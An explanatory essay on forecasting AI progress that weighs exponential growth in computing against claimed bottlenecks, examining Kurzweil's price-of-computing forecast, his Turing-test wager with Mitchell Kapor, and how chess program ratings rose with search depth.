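# Exponential growth in computing versus stalled problems in AI: how to judge which trend applies

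## The two arguments and what each assumes

The computation that goes into the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems has grown by a roughly constant factor every year. Many forecasters predict rapid progress in AI because they expect the abilities of these systems to keep rising with computation. This is the trend argument. Other researchers reply with the bottleneck argument, that some parts of intelligence, such as common sense or the grasp of concepts, do not come from more computation, and that progress towards human-level AI will stall until somebody has a new idea. People were making both arguments long before today's chatbots existed.

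The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. Someone can accept every point on the graph of computing power and still think that AI is a century away from having common sense. The two sides usually disagree about a step in the reasoning from the graph to the forecast, which is easy to miss until both arguments are written out.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each time. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a training run took 1 unit of computation at the start, later runs would take 5 units after one year, 25 after two, 125 after three and 625 after four. At this rate, the computation doubles every 5.2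 months.

On an ordinary graph, a series that grows fivefold each year looks almost flat in its early years, and the last year is far above the rest. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis is a multiplication by ten, or an order of magnitude. The same series then becomes a straight line that climbs about 0.7 of a step each year, because five is about ten to the power 0.7. A straight line is easy to extend, which is a good part of the trend argument's appeal.

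No physical quantity grows like this for ever. The standard model of growth that runs into a ceiling is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with the formula

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 that the curve is nearly exponential. The growth rate is k times the share of the ceiling still unused. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows at 99% of the rate k, and one at 10% still grows at 90% of it, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. This is why *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) can fit an S-curve to the same record of AI performance that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits with an exponential.

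A limit on one technology does not settle which argument is right either. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), a classic statement of the trend argument, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. He claims that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

### The trend argument

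Written as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. An input to AI, usually computing power, grows exponentially and will go on doing so for the period of the forecast.
2. Capability rises with that input, in a way that past data reveal and that will still hold at much larger amounts.
3. The goal corresponds to some particular amount of the input.

It follows that AI will reach the goal at about the time the input reaches that amount. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known recent version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Situational Awareness* counts about half an order of magnitude of growth a year from computing power and another half from better algorithms, plus further gains from turning chatbots into agents that act on their own. Four years of such growth, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4, had taken AI from roughly a preschooler's abilities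 to a smart high-schooler's, and Aschenbrenner expected another jump of that size by 2027.

Nobody knows how much computation human-level AI requires, but the third premise can be far off without moving the forecast date much. If a forecaster underestimates the requirement tenfold, growth of fivefold a year makes up the error in about 17 months, and a hundredfold error takes just under three years. Kurzweil makes the same point about estimates of the brain's computing capacity. But this tolerance depends entirely on the second premise. If capability does not follow computation, no amount of computation corresponds to human-level AI, and the calculation cannot produce a date.

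The second premise links the input trend to the capability trend, and it is easy to present evidence for the first as if it were evidence for the second. The AI researcher François Chollet complains in *The Singularity is not coming* that people support claims of exponential progress with figures such as the number of patents filed each year, which measures how many people work in a field but is a poor measure of how fast it advances.

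Even good measures of capability are hard to compare with measures of input. While training computation has grown fivefold a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's summary measure of what models can do, has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. METR measures the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. The time horizon at 50% probability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Capability has therefore grown linearly on one scale and exponentially on the other, so describing a trend as exponential is of little use by itself. The forecast depends on whether capability and input move together, and whether they will continue to.

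Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, wrote this link down as an equation:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the computation spent on training, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. Effective compute is A times C. The model is built on the assumption that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power, so A grows in proportion to the growth of computing. Both the time horizon and computing power grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Within the model, this can only happen if F, the function relating effective compute to the time horizon, is a power law, meaning that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always multiplies the time horizon by another fixed factor. If the growth rate of computing then halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

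They checked the idea on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training computation. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each family and test, over about four orders of magnitude, though the points flattened somewhat at the top. Adjusting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data raised the figure to 95%, but they do not regard the evidence as decisive. F is also only a curve through past results. It doesn't explain why more computation should make longer tasks possible, so it gives no indication of where the relation might break.

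Results on other tests are less regular. Developers can predict quite well how a language model's error in guessing the next word will fall as the model grows, but its performance on useful tasks may not improve as predictably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found predictable improvement in only 39% of the cases they reanalysed. Sometimes an ability appears only above a certain size, and sometimes performance gets worse before it gets better. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. These findings count against treating the second premise as a law that holds for each task. They are weaker evidence against the broad trend, because performance can rise overall even if it rises irregularly.

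### The bottleneck argument

The bottleneck argument starts from Kurzweil's concession that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI. It also requires software, which Kurzweil expected to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves attacked this step in a 2011 article, which AI Impacts sets out premise by premise in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that the software must come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch, and that none of these is improving exponentially. Science moves irregularly, they said, and each level of understanding uncovers a more complicated level beneath it. They called this the "complexity brake". According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they expected it to slow progress greatly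 unless rare and unexpected insights change the course of the science.

The general form is short.

1. The goal requires some ability X.
2. X does not improve as the growing input grows.

The goal must therefore wait for a new idea, and nobody can extrapolate the date of an idea.

The best-known illustration of the second premise appears in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. It comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised the belief that every improvement in a program is a step along a continuum that ends in true AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Taller trees do take the monkey higher, so a trend can be real without leading to the goal. AI may or may not be in the same position. In 2021, Mitchell described it as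 still under debate whether larger networks and more data could produce understanding or "something more fundamental is missing". The second premises of the two arguments give opposing answers to this question.

The bottleneck argument also has weaknesses. X may be how humans reach the goal, while a machine gets there another way. There may also be no agreed test for X, so nobody could check whether it is improving. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism of Allen, that without comparable measures of progress, it is hard to tell whether a slow advance over a long distance will miss a particular date. The conclusion is also weaker than its proponents tend to assume, because an idea whose arrival nobody can predict might come in fifty years or next month. To get from "unpredictable" to "not by 2045", Allen must also assume that such ideas come slowly.

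Trend forecasters reply by treating ideas as one more input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better algorithms have historically added a two- to sixfold gain in performance per year. If thousands of researchers each contribute small improvements, the total may grow smoothly even though no single discovery is predictable. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A gain in efficiency means that a known result now takes less computation, and steady gains of this kind do not guarantee that anyone will find the idea needed for a new kind of result.

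### Three different bottleneck claims

People who predict that AI will "hit a wall" can mean different things, and evidence for one of these predictions may be irrelevant to another.

They may mean that the input trend will stop. This can be assessed without a theory of intelligence, using evidence about chips, electricity, data and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes exponential growth in the main inputs as technically feasible until about 2030 and says experts disagree about what follows. There are already signs of strain. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 and well below the growth of the largest training runs. Leading companies have outpaced growth in the world's supply by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI points out that this cannot go on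 for many years. They have also trained their models for longer, and Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

A shortage of one input need not halt the whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the outcome depend on how complementary the inputs are: if better algorithms can stand in for scarce data, the scarcity matters little, and if they cannot, data set the pace for everything else. Slower growth in computing would also delay AI without singling out any ability. Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. (The model assumes that AI does not speed up its own research, which is itself in dispute.)

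Someone else may grant that computing power will keep growing but claim that it will do nothing for X. The useful evidence here comes from testing X on a series of systems that differ in computation and little else, not from facts about chip factories. If the scores stay flat over several orders of magnitude of computation while scores on other tests rise, that supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because some abilities appear suddenly at a certain size. Rising scores can also mislead. Mitchell describes language tests on which machines outscored people by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without having the general skill the tests were named after. A fair test of X therefore needs problems unlike those in the training data. If X improves with more computation and the same methods, the claim was wrong, but if it improves only after a new method is introduced, the claim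 was right about the old methods, even if the new one came soon.

The complaint may instead be that computing power does help with X, but too slowly to matter. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Yet exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains. Ten times the computation, for example, improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. Search in games shows how this can happen. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier observed more generally, in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the website Edge, that the problems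 processors have to solve also grow impressively.

Whether progress is too slow depends on how fast computing power grows and on the unit used to measure progress. A tenfold increase in computing power takes 17 months at the recent pace of AI training, but more than six years if it doubles every two years, the rate people associate with Moore's law. A third of a degree has a plain practical meaning, but a steady rise in chess rating is harder to call slow, because equal steps on that scale multiply the odds of winning. To judge a claim of this kind, a forecaster needs the gain per tenfold increase, the distance still to go and the price of each further tenfold increase. The forecaster can then calculate a date, even if it is a distant one. The price may be decisive because, as Thompson and colleagues warn, exponential growth in computing means exponential growth in cost once hardware stops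 getting cheaper.

The eight cases that follow run from Kurzweil's forecast and computer chess to the current dispute over AI that speeds up AI research. They are useful because both arguments were made in each case, about different inputs and different supposedly missing abilities, and because several have run long enough to compare the arguments with what happened. The questions for each case are whether the forecasters had measured the link from input to capability or only the input, and which bottleneck claim the sceptics were making. Where the missing ability did arrive, a further question is whether it came from more computation, a new method, or a new method that would have been useless without the computation.

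## Kurzweil's forecast from the falling price of computing

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on an integrated circuit would double every year for at least another decade. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, or 41% a year. According to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*, the later forecast has held since, although Moore had no empirical evidence that the trend would last. Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not the speed or cost of a computer.

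Kurzweil wanted a trend that would continue beyond integrated circuits. For the 2001 essay, he plotted the speed of 49 famous calculators and computers, in instructions per second per $1,000 of inflation-adjusted price. The series runs from electromechanical machines used in the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. Under his law of accelerating returns, a new computing technology replaces each one that reaches its limit, and calculations per dollar keep growing exponentially. He extends the law to every evolutionary process, including life, but his AI forecast depends only on the computing part.

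Even on a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards. The computing that a dollar bought had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time of the essay. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth, because the growth rate was itself growing. The appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives it from a small model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

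V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Knowledge improves computers, which then produce knowledge faster. Together the two equations give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the resources the world spends on computing, which also grow exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, so the relative growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, which rises with spending.

The curve is finite at every date. A mathematical singularity would need faster feedback, such as dW/dt = W². Kurzweil finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He uses "the Singularity" to mean a time when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

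The model's weak point is its second equation, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, no matter how much engineers have already discovered.

### From the price curve to 2029 and 2045

To forecast AI from the price of computing, Kurzweil needed to know how much computing a brain does. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In the 2005 appendix he used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. A simulation of the details inside every neuron and connection would need about 10^19.

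The price curve is a formula fitted to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives just over 10^16 for 2023, so $1,000 should then buy the equivalent of one brain. The price of a brain should fall to one cent by about 2037, and by about 2049 $1,000 should buy 10^26 calculations per second, which Kurzweil equates with the whole human race. If the right figure for the brain is 10^19, a thousand times higher, the first date moves only to about 2031.

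Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI a few years after the first crossing, because the software has to be ready too. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in his 2005 book that computers with human-level hardware and software would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes a stronger forecast, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

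The same account gives Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The price curve yields a figure of this size. The appendix puts the world's yearly spending on computing at about a trillion dollars, or a billion times $1,000. Once $1,000 buys as much calculation as the human race performs, a year's spending buys a billion times humanity's capacity. The formula gives a date of about 2049 for this, and growth in spending would make it earlier. But the billionfold increase is in calculations per second, and intelligence would increase as much only if it rises in proportion to calculation. Kurzweil had a century of data on the price of computing but no comparable data on what computers could do.

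### What happened to the hardware

Part of the old trend broke within a few years of the essay. Kurzweil had explained that smaller transistors help in two ways, because more of them fit on a chip and each runs faster. Together the two effects quadrupled computing power every two years. The speed gain depended on each transistor's power use shrinking along with its size. This stopped around 2005 to 2007 because very small transistors leak current and heat the chip. According to Wikipedia figures reproduced in *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025), clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, has stayed at about 4 billion since 2005.

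The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the stall mainly to power consumption, which had become too high at faster clock speeds. Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot* continued to 2016, but its source note shows that the points from 2001 onwards came from the 2002 edition of an industry roadmap. Most of those points were therefore plans, which the industry did not carry out.

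Kurzweil's main claim was about calculations per dollar, so the stall refuted only a forecast about clock speed. Instead of raising clock speeds, chip makers put several slower processors on each chip, and the National Research Council announced the end of the era in which computers do one thing after another. Programs that had to run in sequence stopped getting much faster, but neural networks, which underlie today's AI, benefited greatly because most of their work is multiplications that can run side by side. Kurzweil had foreseen some of this in an interview for Edge's *The Singularity*, where he said he expected massively parallel computers based on biological models.

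Kurzweil's forecast depends on how much computing power a dollar buys, which Epoch AI now measures for AI chips. Its *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

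At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. A bit-operation count multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so one 8-bit multiplication counts as eight. The comparison below treats each bit-operation as one of Kurzweil's calculations, which is generous to him.

| | Kurzweil's formula | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time around 2025 | 11 months | 1.7 years |
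| Gain in price-performance, 2016 to 2025 | about 770-fold | 37-fold (Nvidia's P100 to its GB300) |
| Calculations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | 2023 | about 2030, at the recent rate |

The shortfall at the end of 2025 is about eightyfold. Counting 8-bit operations instead would make the shortfall eight times larger and move the crossing to about 2036. If Kurzweil meant dollars of the year 2000, each worth almost two of today's, either crossing date would be a year and a half earlier. Epoch AI also prices the chip without the server around it and uses the maker's maximum speed. By any of these measures, the hardware arrives between five and thirteen years later than Kurzweil forecast.

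The growth rate is stronger evidence against the law of accelerating returns than the delay is. Kurzweil thought computing per dollar was doubling every year in 2001 and would be doubling even faster by now. Instead, the doubling time has lengthened to 1.7 years. Growth is still exponential, but it is no longer accelerating. Slower growth also makes the forecast more sensitive to errors in Kurzweil's estimate of how much computing the brain needs. If the brain needs a thousand times more than he assumed, the forecast date is eight years later under his formula, but seventeen years later if growth is 49% a year.

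The sixth technology has not taken over either. AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits, which engineers have specialised for one kind of arithmetic and adapted to shorter numbers. Kurzweil was right that growth would continue after one way of speeding up computers failed, but it continued mostly through changes within the fifth technology.

The falling price of computing has mattered less to AI than one might expect, because companies stopped waiting for computing to become cheap. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 49% gain in price-performance, this accounts for the fivefold yearly growth in training computation, so most of that recent growth comes from higher spending. Kurzweil calculated when a household could buy a brain's worth of hardware for $1,000, but a laboratory can buy it much sooner. A single H100,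 an Nvidia chip that cost about $26,000 in 2025, performs more than 10^16 bit-operations a second, and the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million of them. By Kurzweil's lower estimate, that data centre has the capacity of more than two million brains, or about 300,000 if one counts 8-bit operations. If this much hardware were enough to produce the matching ability, the effect would be obvious. For anyone with enough money, software became the limit well before a brain's worth of hardware cost $1,000.

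### Objections to the curve

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew at a roughly constant rate of about 35% a year over that period, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by the same factor.

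This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's model, in which knowledge grows at a rate of c₁c₂N, so eighteen times the resources should produce eighteen times the growth rate. The comparison is loose, because N stands for spending on computing, whereas Bloom and colleagues counted research effort. Still, it suggests that the feedback from better tools offset only part of the growing difficulty, and that the industry made up the rest by hiring. Such a trend can last for decades and look like a law, but it continues only if someone is willing to keep increasing the effort.

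Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher on technology, had attacked the evidence for the trend. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that people had stretched Moore's observation about the cheapest way to make a chip to cover processor speed, the economics of computing and even the development of society. Tuomi checked these popular versions against the record and found that they had not held in the preceding decades. The warning also applies to Kurzweil's graph, because a line through 49 famous machines depends on which machines became famous and on what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil notes in the essay that the data from 2000 onwards assume the simpler calculations of neural networks, which are at least a hundred times cheaper, and reckons that this change of unit is equivalent to about six years of growth.

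Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, made a more general objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that growth in nature follows a logistic curve, and that what looks like endless exponential growth is the early part of such a curve. Kurzweil accepts this for each technology but not for the succession of technologies as a whole. He replies that an evolutionary process has practically unlimited resources to draw on, because every generation supplies better tools for the next, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not matter this century. The slower growth since 2001 fits Modis's view better than it fits a double exponential. But ordinary exponential growth at a lower rate would produce the same data, so the slowdown does not establish where a ceiling lies or whether one is within reach.

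### Two views of how to get the software

Kurzweil always acknowledged that software was the more controversial half of his forecast. He expected scientists to reverse engineer the brain by first slicing and scanning frozen brains, then using better scanners on living ones, and by about 2030 sending robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record every connection. He also applied the trend argument to knowledge of the brain. According to AI Impacts, he claimed in his 2005 book that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of the databases holding the results were both doubling about once a year, and that the ability to model the brain followed close behind.

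Allen and Greaves aimed their 2011 article at this second use. They wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would hold only if scientific understanding of the brain accelerated massively. AI Impacts lists their examples of unpredictable advances, including the discovery that the brain can rewire itself. In passages collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they applied the complexity brake to the study of natural systems in general and found the same irregular progress in nuclear fusion and cancer research. Their chief example was the brain, and in an extract from The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that closer inspection keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

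Better scanners would not release the brake. Big Think quotes their comparison with flight, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate the bird flying, because one also has to know how the parts work together. They thought building intelligence from scratch would be no easier. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and medical programs with extensive knowledge of anatomy could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

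Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had answered only the essay. He said he had written the book to address exactly these criticisms, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated.

Kurzweil's main argument about complexity in his answer to Allen was one he had already used against Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He argued that the connections in a brain contain about a million times more information than the human genome, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. It specifies a much simpler set of processes, which start from partly random wiring and organise themselves as the person encounters the world. Engineers would therefore have to find the design and the learning process, and could leave the detail to experience. Kurzweil explicitly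 rejected programming intelligence link by link, as in Cyc, a project that stores knowledge as hand-written statements.

The language models of the 2020s tested both positions in a way that neither side had planned for. Their developers scanned no brains and had no theory of human cognition. They trained artificial neural networks, which only slightly resemble real neurons, on huge amounts of text. Allen and Greaves had written that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". The singularity has not happened, so in the strict sense their claim stands. But their reason for it is now much weaker, because systems built without that understanding converse, write programs and answer the question about the tightrope walker. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience correctly, but slow progress in neuroscience did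 not mean slow progress in AI.

Kurzweil's preferred route fared no better, since brain scanning contributed almost nothing to these systems. The scenario that the essay mentions first, then passes over for a "most compelling" one, held up better. In it, people would train massively parallel neural networks to understand language, and the machines would then read the world's literature on their own. Kurzweil expected computers to be reading with understanding by the second decade of the century, which was somewhat early. His genome argument also held up well, since the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the billions of numbers that the model acquires in training.

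Both sides assumed that the software would come mainly from understanding the brain, and both were wrong about that. Allen and Greaves were still right that the falling price of computing could not show when a method would arrive. A reader in 2001 could not have used Kurzweil's formula to predict which kind of network would work or when someone would find it.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil also put money on the forecast. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made the first wager registered with the Long Now Foundation, which administers long-term bets. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records Kapor's prediction that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

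In his written argument, Kurzweil summarized his forecast that computing power would be ample and that the accelerating study of the brain would supply the software. Kapor made one of the clearest bottleneck arguments of the period. He pointed out that a judge may bring up anything in human experience, and that people learn most of what they know about that experience by living it, in a body and with emotions. Most of this knowledge is tacit and nobody has ever written it down, so a machine that learns by reading cannot acquire it.

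Kapor had thus named the missing ability and explained why more reading would not supply it. The bet also gave the two men an agreed test, which disputes about bottlenecks usually lack. The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are demanding. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third chooses three judges and three human participants, known as foils, whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may all invent their life stories.

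The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must declare it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. If the judges could see no difference and ranked the candidates at random, the computer would meet the second condition in only 56% of trials, so a perfect imitation could fail by chance. The general rules do not specify how many trials in a session the computer must pass.

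In 2025 a machine passed a shorter version of the test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people, some of them psychology students and the rest recruited online, play 1,023 games. In each game, a participant exchanged messages for up to five minutes with another person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which shows that they were not simply guessing.

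Both language models got these results because they were told to play a character, an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and rarely writes more than a few words. Without the character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen don't think this seriously weakens the results, because developers could train the same behaviour into a model. But the character's short replies and professed ignorance also gave the judge little evidence, and it is far from clear that they would fool a prepared judge who had two hours to ask questions.

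The participants mostly tested the models on what Kapor had considered out of reach. In 61% of games they made small talk about daily life or personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Yet questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to spot the machine. Saying something bizarre worked better, as did trying a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Text evidently contains a great deal of supposedly tacit knowledge, at least enough to sustain a few minutes' conversation about it.

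That may not be enough to win the bet. The wager requires two-hour interviews and judges selected by a committee, whereas Jones and Bergen used ordinary participants. It also compares the computer with three people instead of one. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests and expert judges as the next step. Expert judges would probably make more use of the tricks that worked, though developers could also train a model to resist them.

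Kurzweil has been cautious about claiming victory. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he found it unconvincing and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The wager runs until the end of 2029, when the rules provide for a final session if no computer has passed. Metaculus users put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85% in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a forecasting question open from May 2020 to the end of 2029. Their central estimate for the first pass of a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges was April 2029, about eight months before the wager's deadline.

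## Chess and Go

Chess programmers had a way to measure how much ability improved with more computing, which Kurzweil lacked. Chess federations already rated human players on a common scale, so anyone could place a program on that scale and see how its rating rose as the machine got faster.

Few people expected faster computers to be enough to master chess. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts that the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed chess as a challenge for intelligent machines in 1950 because people thought that playing it well required thinking. He believed brute force would produce a weak player at best, because the number of possible positions grows so quickly.

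### What one more half-move is worth

A classic chess program builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch, mainly by counting pieces. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

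A move by one side is a half-move, or ply. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking one half-move deeper should take about 30 times the work. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once the program finds one that refutes it. If the program looks at the best moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about the square root of 30, or five to six.

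The Elo rating, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, converts a lead of d points into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player is rated about 1500 and national-level players are rated above 2000.

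Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, measured how much searching deeper improved a program's play on this scale. He had Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play copies of itself that searched one half-move deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the results. In 1982, across 100 games at depths of three to eight half-moves, each extra half-move added an average of 246 points. In a second experiment with Joe Condon in 1983, across 300 games at depths of four to nine, the average gain was 217.

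Suppose, in round numbers, that searching one half-move deeper adds 200 rating points and takes six times as much computing. Six is 2 to the power 2.58, so each doubling of computing power adds 200 / 2.58, or about 77 points. If computing power doubles every two years, the rating rises at a steady rate of about 39 points a year.

Thompson's experiments were weak evidence for such a rule because he played only 20 games per pairing, and Heinz calculates that detecting a change in the gain from one depth to the next would take at least 1,000. But other measurements were close to it. Neil Thompson and colleagues compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had assumed 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling, when planning their hardware.

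Deeper search brings diminishing returns. Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself and found that searching the seventh half-move added 169 rating points, but the twelfth added only 84. At greater depths, the deeper-searching version lost about as often as it had at shallower ones, but it won less and drew more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a neural-network program rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase added only 137 points, or 41 per doubling, but by then the program was far above 2,882, the highest rating any human has achieved.

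Even so, the best programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line from the mid-1960s to 2011, partly because the software also improved. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament with a performance rating of 2,898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. Neil Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but their method counts any software improvement that came at the same steady pace as an effect of computing power. The 73 points per doubling therefore probably overstates how much faster hardware would have improved an unchanged program.

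### Forecasts of a computer champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) rates the best program at about 800 points in 1956 and over 2,700 in 1997. At 77 points per doubling of computing power, closing that gap takes about 25 doublings, so the computing power used by chess programs would have had to double every five months to meet the deadline. It actually doubled about every two years. Nobody could have made this calculation in 1957, because nobody had measured the gain per doubling. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions highly successful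 and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

The sceptics did better at first. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, as part of a wider case against AI, pointed out that the chess programs of the day played badly and argued that strong players see where to look instead of counting out moves. A program called MacHack beat him two years later. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, a program running on a mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

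Levy had grown bolder by 1973. In a passage from that year reproduced by PaperBackSwap, he cited "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades" and suggested that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He may well have been right about the concepts, but he wrongly assumed that better play depended on new ones. Programs were improving by searching deeper with much the same ideas.

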